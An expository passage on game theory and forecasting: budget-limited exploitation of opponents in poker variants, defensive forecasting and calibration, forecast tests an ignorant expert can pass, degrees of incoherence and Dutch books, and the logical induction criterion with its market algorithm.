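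A program can also accept a fixed level of risk on every hand. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) describes a method in which the user sets a budget and the program never plays a strategy whose exploitability exceeds it. In the bluffing game, a budget of 0.10 would let the bettor bluff with 70 percent of worthless hands and gain 0.05 from the opponent who calls a quarter of bets, even though that opponent gives no gifts.

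The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and looks for a better one at set points in the match, in four steps.

1. It compares the opponent's behaviour with equilibrium play. In Leduc hold'em, it sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, according to the betting round, the strength of the hand and whether the opponent faces a raise. It then puts an interval around the frequency of each action in each group. It flags an action only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
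2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30 percent of the time in some group, and the interval for this opponent runs from 45 to 75 percent. The model raises the folding rate by 15 points, the smallest deviation that fits the interval, and not by the 30 points that the middle of the interval suggests. Where the program has flagged nothing, the model plays the equilibrium strategy.
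3. It computes a data-biased response to this model at one of seven values of p, from 0 to 0.9. It can move up by at most two values at a time.
4. It computes an exact best response to the new strategy, and so its exploitability. If this is within the budget, the program starts using the strategy. If not, it discards the strategy and keeps or returns to a lower p.

The intervals in the first step come from confidence sequences. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid for a single check of the data, and a program that kept checking would eventually find a deviation by chance. A confidence sequence is wider, but it stays valid however often the program checks. Li and Huang set the widths so that the chance of even one false alarm during a match, across all groups and actions, is at most 5 percent. This limit assumes that the opponent doesn't change strategy, and it depends on some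 simplifications in how the program estimates hidden cards.

The safety guarantee holds without those assumptions because the last step does not use the model. A bad model can reduce the program's profit but cannot push its expected loss past the budget. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an earlier method that is safe only with high probability, because it relies on a set of possible strategies that probably includes the opponent's real one.

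The limit on a restricted Nash response's exploitability holds however wrong the opponent model is, though it can be loose. A program that follows the gift rule also measures a strategy's exploitability before using it. Li and Huang's claim that earlier guarantees weaken when the model is wrong is therefore too sweeping. The two methods differ mainly in where their allowance for risk comes from. A program that follows the gift rule never expects to fall behind the game's value over a match, while one with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand could in principle lose that much on every hand.

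### What the checked strategies earned

Li and Huang first measured the trade-off in Leduc hold'em with perfect models of the opponents. Against an opponent who called far too often, a response with p at 0.5 achieved 46 percent of the best response's gain and had 6 percent of its exploitability. With p at 0.3 or below, exploitability stayed under 0.06 chips per hand against every opponent shown. The most exploitable strategy, at 3.01 chips per hand, was the full best response to the opponent who differed least from equilibrium. Many actions are almost equally good against such an opponent, but a best response always takes the slightly better one, which makes it very unbalanced.

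They then had the program learn about each of 24 opponents during 800-hand matches. Half the opponents made one or two blatant errors, and the other half deviated slightly everywhere. The "yes/no gate" in the table plays the equilibrium strategy but tests a suspected weakness on one hand in ten. It switches to a full best response only after the tests have clearly made money. The gains are in chips per hand above the game's value, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

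| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Checked response, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Data-biased response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Yes/no gate | 0.034 | 11 | not certified |

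The checked response earned 6.2 times as much as the gate and never exceeded its budget. But the gate is a weak baseline, because it lost money to three opponents by repeatedly paying for inconclusive tests. A data-biased response with p fixed at 0.5 earned 92 percent as much as the checked response and also happened to stay within the budget. Adjusting p during the match therefore added little profit, and the method's main benefit is the guarantee that it stays within the budget. Without this guarantee, the coin flip used the same model and earned slightly more, but its exploitability reached almost 14 times the budget.

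On a subset of six opponents, Li and Huang compared different budgets with different fixed values of p:

| Setting | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| p fixed at 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| p fixed at 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| Budget 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Budget 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.254 |
| p fixed at 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |

The two approaches lie on almost the same curve. With a fixed p, though, the user learns only afterwards how exploitable the strategy is, and p = 0.7 would have exceeded an exploitability limit of 0.15 by 65 percent.

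Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents designed to punish it. One made obvious mistakes as bait, then switched to a best response once the program began exploiting them. The checked program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, while a version with no budget lost 1.25. Against an opponent who played a best response on every hand, the version with no budget lost 1.79 chips per hand, while the checked program's expected loss never exceeded 0.064. Across three small games and 36,000 hands, no expected loss exceeded the limit the program had calculated. Since that limit follows from a proof, these tests mainly confirm that the code works.

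### The cost of waiting for evidence

The checked program captured only 18 percent of what a best response with perfect knowledge would have earned. Much of the shortfall arises because the program waits to confirm a flaw before exploiting it. If an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the program needs about 1,000 observations of that kind of decision to confirm the difference, but an 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 observations of each kind. With a version of the test better suited to long matches, the program acted against only 1 of the 12 slightly flawed opponents within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000.

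A program may fail to exploit a large error if the opponent rarely makes it. In a ten-card version of Leduc hold'em, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The checked program gained nothing from these blunders in 800 hands, because the situation in which they occurred came up too rarely.

Gains were also tiny against opponents that the researchers had not designed by hand. Against 12 partly trained liar's dice strategies, a best response could win between 0.03 and 0.48 chips per hand, depending on the strategy. The checked program won only 0.0065 on average, but this was still more than the other methods won.

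### Games too large to check

The check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but it needs an exact best response, which nobody can compute in full no-limit hold'em. A limited attack such as local best response cannot replace the exact one, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and staying within a budget requires an upper bound. Li and Huang leave a sound approximate check to future work.

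Programs for larger games instead combine restricted Nash responses with search during play. Most of these searches stop after a few moves and evaluate the position as if both players will play well from then on, so they miss chances to exploit later mistakes. Milec and colleagues avoid this by ending the search much as Pluribus does, with a choice among a few strategies for later play, except that the modeled opponent follows the model instead of choosing. The search therefore accounts for all the mistakes the model predicts. In poker and battleship, this more than doubled the winnings from opponents whose mistakes came after the point where the search stopped.

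## How a forecaster can keep a bettor from winning

When a person's probabilities contradict each other, a bettor can profit from them at once. A person with consistent probabilities can also lose money, but more slowly. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, in a place where it rains on 70 percent of days, will lose to a bettor who keeps betting on rain. In a 2001 book, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk turned this kind of test into a repeated game. In their 2005 paper, *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, they asked how well a forecaster can play it.

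### The forecasting game

The game has three players, called Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. Skeptic, the bettor, starts with a capital of 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Forecaster announces a probability p that some event, such as rain, will happen.
2. Skeptic chooses a stake s, the number of tickets to buy at price p. Each ticket pays 1 if the event happens. A negative stake means selling tickets.
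3. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Skeptic's capital then changes by s(y − p). Skeptic may never risk more than the current capital, since a bettor with unlimited credit could recover any loss with a larger bet. Skeptic wins if the capital grows without limit, and otherwise Forecaster wins.

Skeptic can stake a tenth of the capital every day against the forecaster who always says 0.5. A wet day multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a dry day by 0.95. If it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, the capital grows to about 6.5. After 1,000 days at the same rate, it is above 100 million.

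If the forecasts are the true probabilities, every stake has an average gain of zero, and the chance that Skeptic's capital ever grows from 1 to C is at most 1/C. A Skeptic who turns 1 into 100 therefore has strong evidence against the forecasts. The mathematician Jean Ville proved a converse in 1939. For any event to which the forecasts give a probability below ε, some betting strategy multiplies the capital by more than 1/ε if the event happens. Any statistical test of the forecasts can therefore be expressed as a betting strategy. Skeptic can also run several tests at once by dividing the capital among them, and wins if any of them succeeds.

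### The defensive forecasting lemma

Skeptic has the advantage of seeing the forecast before betting. Suppose instead that Skeptic must first announce a rule S(p) that gives the stake for every forecast p that Forecaster might make. Call the rule continuous if a tiny change in the forecast makes only a tiny change in the stake. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer 2018, first presented in 2005) proves that if S is continuous, Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever gaining anything. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) credits Leonid Levin with stating the result in different terms in 1976.

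The proof is short. Skeptic's gain is S(p)(y − p). A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so there are only three cases:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, Forecaster announces that p, and Skeptic bets nothing.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that are worth at most 1, so the gain S(1)(y − 1) is zero or negative.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away, so the gain S(0)y is zero or negative.

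Each case covers both outcomes, so Reality can look at the forecast before choosing y and Skeptic still gains nothing.

Suppose Skeptic looks for forecasts that have been too low or too high in the past. For each earlier round i, Skeptic multiplies Forecaster's error, yᵢ − pᵢ, by the similarity 1 − |p − pᵢ| between the old forecast pᵢ and the new forecast p. The stake S(p) is the sum of these products. This example ignores the credit limit, since the lemma still holds if Skeptic may go into debt. In the first round S(p) is zero for every p, and Forecaster arbitrarily chooses 0.5.

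| Round | Stake if p = 0 | Stake if p = 0.5 | Stake if p = 1 | Forecast | Outcome | Skeptic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −1.06 | 0.417 | 1 | 0 |

In round 2 the stake is positive for every forecast, so Forecaster says 1. The event doesn't happen, so the forecast is completely wrong, but Skeptic still loses money because no one can profit from buying at a price of 1. In round 4 the stake changes sign between forecasts of 0.5 and 1 and is zero at 0.75, so Forecaster says 0.75. Over the five rounds the forecasts add up to 3.17, and the event happens three times. Forecaster gets this close without knowing anything about how Reality chooses.

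### Why a discontinuous stake forces Forecaster to randomise

Now suppose Skeptic buys one ticket if the forecast p is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. The number of tickets bought then jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero. If Reality makes it rain exactly when p is below 0.5, Skeptic gains 1 − p after a low forecast and p after a high one. That is at least 0.5 every round, so no single forecast avoids the loss. Vovk and Shafer show that with larger stakes, Skeptic can double the capital every round.

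In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid proved that no deterministic forecasting method works on every sequence of outcomes. They did this by constructing, for any given method, a sequence in which it always rains after a forecast below 0.5 and never rains after any other.

Forecaster can keep Skeptic's average gain small by randomising, provided Reality has to choose the outcome before seeing which forecast came up. Suppose Forecaster says 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. If it rains, Skeptic gains 0.51 by betting on rain at 0.49 or loses 0.49 by betting against it at 0.51, an average gain of 0.01. The average is the same if it stays dry. Poker players likewise have to keep the result of each random choice secret.

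Skeptic still gains 0.01 per round on average, which adds up over a long game. Forecaster can prevent this by moving the two forecasts closer together each round. If the distance between them halves every time, Skeptic's total expected gain stays below 0.02. This increasing precision is necessary. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) proves that Skeptic and Reality can win if Forecaster's possible forecasts always stay some fixed distance apart, for example if Forecaster announces only whole percentages.

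Vovk and Shafer used von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that randomising works against any betting rule. In each round, Forecaster and Reality play a zero-sum game in which Forecaster loses whatever Skeptic gains. If Forecaster knew that Reality would make it rain with probability q, saying q would reduce Skeptic's average gain to

S(q)[q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q] = 0.

By the minimax theorem, Forecaster therefore has a random mixture of forecasts that works whatever q is, except for an arbitrarily small error that comes from using a finite list of forecasts. Vovk later derived the randomised method from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in Skeptic's rule. His version randomises between only two forecasts, which can be as close together as Forecaster likes.

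### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when the forecast is a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that their proof came out in 1991 but took seven years to get into a journal, after many editors rejected it, saying the result "cannot be true".

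Hart's proof, which he first suggested in 1995, also uses the minimax theorem. In it, a forecaster chooses one of N evenly spaced probabilities of rain on each of T days. The calibration error is the average gap between a forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast, weighted by the number of those days.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows Reality's strategy, which may be random and may depend on past forecasts. The forecaster can then calculate the true probability of rain each day and announce the nearest of the N values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error. Chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, because the random variation in n days of weather has a standard deviation of at most ½√n. The total of these variations is largest when the days are spread evenly over the N forecasts. If T is at least N³, the total error is at most 1/N on average.

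So for every strategy Reality might use, the forecaster has a reply with an expected error of at most 1/N. Because the game is finite, the minimax theorem implies that a single randomised strategy achieves this against all of Reality's strategies. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 this way takes 1,000 days, and 0.01 takes a million days, or about 2,700 years. The error guaranteed by this proof shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of days. Hart notes that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about T^(−0.472).

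The minimax argument shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't say what it is. The defensive forecasting lemma gives an explicit method. In the table above, Skeptic's total gain is the sum, over every pair of rounds, of the two errors multiplied together and by their similarity. Forecaster keeps this sum at or below zero. Counting each pair twice and adding the square of each error gives

sum over all i and j of similarity(pᵢ, pⱼ) × errorᵢ × errorⱼ ≤ sum over i of errorᵢ² ≤ T.

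A narrower measure of similarity is close to 1 for forecasts in the same small range and close to 0 otherwise. If m forecasts in some range are too low by b on average, they add about m²b² to the left side, so after T rounds b can be at most about √T/m. After a million rounds, the average error in a range with 100,000 forecasts is at most about 0.01. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, by Vovk (2018), gives exact bounds of this kind.

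These forecasts need no randomisation, but the similarity has to fade gradually at the edges of each range. In the Oakes and Dawid example, the method's forecasts approach 0.5, and no observer who measures them with limited precision can tell which side of 0.5 they are on. A forecaster who wants strict calibration can round the forecasts at random. In steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2.

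Vovk and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as the running frequency of ones. They fell fairly quickly during the zeros. When the ones began, they rose but stalled around 0.5 for a while.

### Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative

If wet and dry days alternate, a forecast of 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can do better. Forecaster can prevent this by including other information, such as whether the date is odd or even, in the measure of similarity. The forecasts must then be unbiased on odd and even days separately, which rules out forecasting 0.5 every day.

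Vovk also points out that these methods can look better calibrated than the true probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather. After 10,000 days, the number of wet days typically differs by about 50 from the 5,000 that the true probabilities predict. Another forecaster says 0.5 on the first day and afterwards repeats the previous day's weather as a certainty. The sum of these forecasts differs from the number of wet days by exactly 0.5 after any number of days, yet the forecaster is completely wrong on about half the days. Vovk has little doubt that true probabilities are more useful than contrived ones, but says it is unclear in what general way they are better.

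### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Calibration therefore can't show that a forecaster knows anything, and neither can many other tests. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. Someone who knows nothing can pass any such test with at least the same chance, on every sequence of outcomes, by using a suitable method of randomising the forecasts. This again follows from the minimax theorem. If Reality's strategy were known, Forecaster could pass with that chance by announcing the true probabilities, so some randomised strategy does at least as well against all of Reality's strategies.

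In 2001 Ehud Lehrer extended Foster and Vohra's result to tests that check the average forecast on many subsets of days, such as those that follow rain. Shmaya extended Sandroni's result in 2008 to cases where the tester can wait forever, for essentially any test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes what this means for a tester, Alice, who wants to hire an expert, Bob. She offers Bob a reward for his forecasts but imposes a larger penalty if they fail her test. Suppose the reward is worth 100, the penalty is 1,000, and the test passes a truthful expert 95 percent of the time. Bob can also pass 95 percent of the time if he is ignorant, so he expects to make at least 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and he accepts the contract. Before seeing any data, Alice knows that he will almost certainly pass. However, the same theorems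 are good news for a forecaster who only wants to be calibrated.

### Tests that resist manipulation

Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that ignorant forecasters cannot be sure of passing. Bob must submit a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. Alice keeps a fixed list of sequences that includes a continuation of every finite history. She rejects the theory if the outcomes match sequences on her list for so long that such matches were extremely unlikely under the theory. A true theory passes with probability one, while any random way of choosing theories fails on some sequences. But given any finite set of probability models, Bob can still pass with a probability close to one under each of them, so the sequences on which he fails may be very unlikely to occur.

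Alice can also restrict the theories she accepts. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers theories in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. A test that only has to pass true theories of this kind can resist manipulation, but Alice has to be confident that the world fits the restriction.

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) limits the forecaster's computing power instead. In its main example, the tester, Alice, reads the outcomes as a number m followed by a list of possible prime factors. She fails the forecaster, Bob, only if the list is correct and his forecasts gave it a probability below ε, given m.

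A truthful forecaster rarely fails. Each m has only one correct factorisation, so if the true probability of seeing it is below ε, the probability of failing is also below ε. But an ignorant forecaster who can pass on every sequence must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε for every m. Anyone could then factor m in about 1/ε attempts by drawing random lists from the forecasts and checking them. Fortnow and Vohra think a fast factoring method is unlikely to exist. They also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving even harder problems, in a class called PSPACE. Alice can run both tests quickly.

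This reply works only for tests designed to require hard computation. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that for every calibration test, researchers have found an efficient algorithm that lets an ignorant forecaster pass. Alice also learns little from the factoring test unless the outcomes happen to encode correct factorisations, which daily weather is very unlikely to do. Logical induction, the subject of the next section, limits the bettors' computing power instead.

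### Forecasting by correcting past mistakes

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, accept that these methods have little to do with foresight. They describe forecasting as bookkeeping. The user decides how to score the forecasts, and an algorithm chooses each one to correct the errors so far. All their basic algorithms follow the three cases of the lemma. When the stake changes sign, ten steps of binary search are enough to find, to within 0.001, the forecast at which the stake is zero.

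The newer guarantees cover decisions as well as calibration. Suppose someone always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. Perdomo and Recht show that, with suitably chosen forecasts, this person's total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed action by at most 2B√(2T). Here B is the most that the outcome can change any action's loss. This is a regret bound like those for poker programs. If B is 1, the average excess loss per round after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.028.

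Forecaster can also do nearly as well as the best of N experts. Under squared error, its total error exceeds the best expert's by at most ln(N)/2, however long the game lasts. For 1,000 experts, this limit is about 3.5. Forecaster can pursue several goals at once, such as calibration and low regret, by adding their measures of similarity.

Bad forecasts can satisfy a guarantee of this sort. If all 1,000 experts are bad, Forecaster can do almost as well as the best of them and still be bad. Some targets are also too easy. Suppose a forecaster has to give an upper limit for each day's temperature that is right 90 percent of the time. An algorithm can meet this target without looking at any temperatures, by announcing an absurdly high limit on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth. To prevent this, Perdomo and Recht require the right frequency within many groups of cases,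 which can depend on the forecast itself. The absurd forecasts would fail in a group that contained only the days with very high limits, because those limits are right every time instead of 90 percent of the time.

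## How a market of beliefs resists bounded traders

The forecaster in the previous section priced one event at a time. Someone who prices several related claims can also lose money immediately if the prices conflict, like the person whose prices for rain and no rain added up to 1.10. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.7 to both "Anna will win the election" and "Ben will win the election". A trader sells the person a ticket on each claim for 0.70, or 1.40 in total. At most one ticket pays out 1, so the trader keeps at least 0.40.

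These bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, though each is acceptable at the bettor's stated probabilities. Nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent probabilities, which are those that obey the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti, building on work by Frank Ramsey, showed that a trader can make one against anyone whose probabilities are incoherent.

A Dutch book is much like a best response in poker, except that a best response earns the most on average, while the trader wants the largest profit guaranteed whatever the election result.

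### Degrees of incoherence

A trader can double the profit from a Dutch book by doubling every stake, so a score for incoherence has to divide the guaranteed profit by the amount at stake. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) proposes two such scores, one that divides by what the person invests in the bets and one that divides by what the trader invests. If each side's investment in a bet is the most it could lose, the person in the example pays 0.70 for each of two tickets and is sure to lose 0.40 of the 1.40, or 29 percent. The trader could lose 0.30 on each ticket and is sure to gain 0.40 on 0.60, or 67 percent.

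Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, divides by the number of tickets instead, which gives 0.20 here. This score also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. The person could become coherent by changing each probability by at most the score, and no smaller limit would be enough. In the example, the person could lower both probabilities by 0.20, to 0.5. The proof uses the minimax theorem, with the trader choosing the bets and an imaginary opponent choosing the outcome. A random mixture of outcomes is a coherent set of probabilities, and the opponent's best mixture is the coherent set closest to the person's own.

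The choice of score can change which of two people is more incoherent. Compare the person above with someone who gives 0.5 to each of three claims, at most one of which can be true:

| | Two claims at 0.7 | Three claims at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit, one ticket on each claim | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Profit per ticket | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Profit as a share of what the trader could lose | 67% | 33% |
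| Loss as a share of what the person could lose | 29% | 33% |

The philosopher Julia Staffel has used measures of this kind to explain how people can approximate an unreachable ideal of coherence. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, objects that these measures are a poor indicator of how useful someone's probabilities are for choosing actions. A person who is coherently certain of something false scores zero, the best possible score, but may still make terrible decisions. Konek proposes measuring practical value with proper scoring rules, which reward accuracy. He shows that there is then always some move towards coherence that improves both accuracy and practical value, provided the scoring rules for the two are similar enough.

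The example of the person who assigns 0.5 to each of three claims also shows why limits on the complexity of a trader's bets matter. Any two of these probabilities add up to 1, so a trader has no sure profit when limited to betting on two claims at a time, but does when allowed to bet on all three. Dragonevskiy defines a series of classes of traders who may combine at most k claims linked by simple logical rules. As with limited attackers in poker, a larger class can raise the score but not lower it. For a fixed k, a computer can check all the permitted bets in polynomial time, but checking for full coherence is NP-complete, so it probably has no efficient general method.

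### Why full coherence asks too much

Coherence also requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it a probability of zero. Someone who has not calculated the digit and sensibly says 10 percent is incoherent either way, and a trader who has calculated it can make a sure profit.

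I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950. The philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990) called for a weaker standard that people with limited reasoning could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues' proposal limits the trader's computing time and allows the trader to make some profit, as long as that profit stays bounded.

### The logical induction criterion

On each day n, their reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence works like one of the tickets above, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the published prices. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of established theorems.

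A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on that day's prices and all earlier ones. The program must write its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The strategy must also be continuous, like the betting rules in the defensive forecasting lemma.

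To value the trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every possible world, meaning every way of labelling all sentences true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on the list so far true. Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the trader's cash plus the value of its shares after n days if world W is the real one. The trader exploits the prices if the set

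{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n}

is bounded below but not bounded above. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 20. On day 19, the sentence is still false in some plausible world, where the trader has lost 9.50. From day 20, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 0.50 a day forever. It never risked more than 9.50, so it exploits the prices. If neither a proof nor a disproof ever appeared, its lowest plausible net worth would fall without limit, and its purchases would not count as exploitation.

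A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the list shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither has a proof of its own. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 0.20 and ten of the other at 0.30 pays 5 for shares worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet this criterion by giving an algorithm that does so. It works as follows:

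1. List all the traders. The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops any program that runs over. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list, and on day n the algorithm runs the first n.
2. Limit what each trader can lose. For each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its trades so that the copy never loses more than b in any plausible world.
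3. Combine the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the possible losses of all the copies together come to at most 2.
4. Find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The search allows a gain of at most 2^(−n) on day n, whichever world is real.

The last step uses a rule for adjusting any list of prices. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. The rule is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost 1 and sells only shares that already cost 0, so it cannot profit in any world. When the market prices only one sentence, this is the defensive forecasting lemma from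 the previous section. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

Two traders illustrate how the prices combine different kinds of knowledge. Let p be the price of a sentence and q the price of its negation. The first trader knows only that exactly one of the two is true, so it buys 1 − p − q shares of each. The second thinks the sentence is worth 0.9 and buys 0.9 − p shares of it. If they have equal weight, they stop trading only when p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The sentence's price matches the second trader's estimate, and the first trader makes the negation's price consistent with it.

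The firm gains at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second and so on, which adds up to less than 1. Suppose some trader could exploit the prices. One of its copies would have a budget large enough that its trades were never scaled down, and that copy's gains would have no upper limit. The firm would get a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most 2 on everything else, so its gains would have no upper limit either. But the firm's gains stay below 1, so no such trader exists.

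The algorithm needs continuous strategies for the same reason that the forecaster did. The sentence "My price on day n is below 0.50" is true and underpriced if its price that day is below 0.50, and false and overpriced otherwise. Traders who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 would therefore profit at any price. When strategies are continuous, a logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 0.50.

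### What follows from the criterion

Every logical inductor has the following properties, whatever algorithm sets its prices. For each property, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who could exploit prices that lacked it.

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and then rising above 0.60, a trader could buy a share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high, gaining at least 0.20 each time. The trader must hold no more than one share, because if it bought 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third, its possible losses would have no limit and its profits would not count as exploitation. Similar traders force the final prices to be coherent.

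Prices also come to reflect patterns before the relevant proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take very long to check. For all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a price close to 1 by day n. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 0.99, wait for the proof, profit by at least 0.01 and repeat. If a pattern looks random to every efficient trader, the price instead matches the frequency of true sentences. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

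Finally, no price falls to zero unless the sentence has a disproof. To see why, suppose that the price of some sentence does approach zero, although nobody can ever disprove it. A trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. All these shares together cost less than 1. Because no disproof ever appears, there is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true, and there the trader's net worth grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the prices. (The full proof has it buy each share gradually to keep the strategy continuous.)

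The trader in this proof may never collect anything, and the sentence may even be false. The definition requires only that the trader risk a limited amount and that basic logic not rule out its becoming arbitrarily rich. A Dutch book has to make money in every possible outcome, so the logical induction criterion gives traders more ways to succeed in this respect, though it limits their computing time.

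### The limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it runs an ever-growing list of traders and finds its prices by brute force. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out but has influenced practical methods. The algorithm also has no way to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

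The guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor could price every sentence absurdly for its first million days and still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. There is also no general way to calculate how long good prices will take. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below 1, and name a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a level that the price fails to stay above after the named day. The price of an unprovable sentence always settles below 1, so one of the searches would succeed. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic.

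Even so, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### Testing promises instead of prices

A logical inductor's prices do not determine what an agent should do. An agent could choose the action with the highest expected value at those prices, but it would need prices for claims about what would happen if it took actions it does not take. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid such claims by judging only the rewards an agent actually receives.

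In their theory, an agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
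- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known amount x, which varies from round to round, and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. It keeps its promise exactly, so the agent can estimate less than x only finitely many times. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, so it eventually has to estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5, and because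 it is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much. To do so, it must almost always choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and choose x when it is above 0.5.

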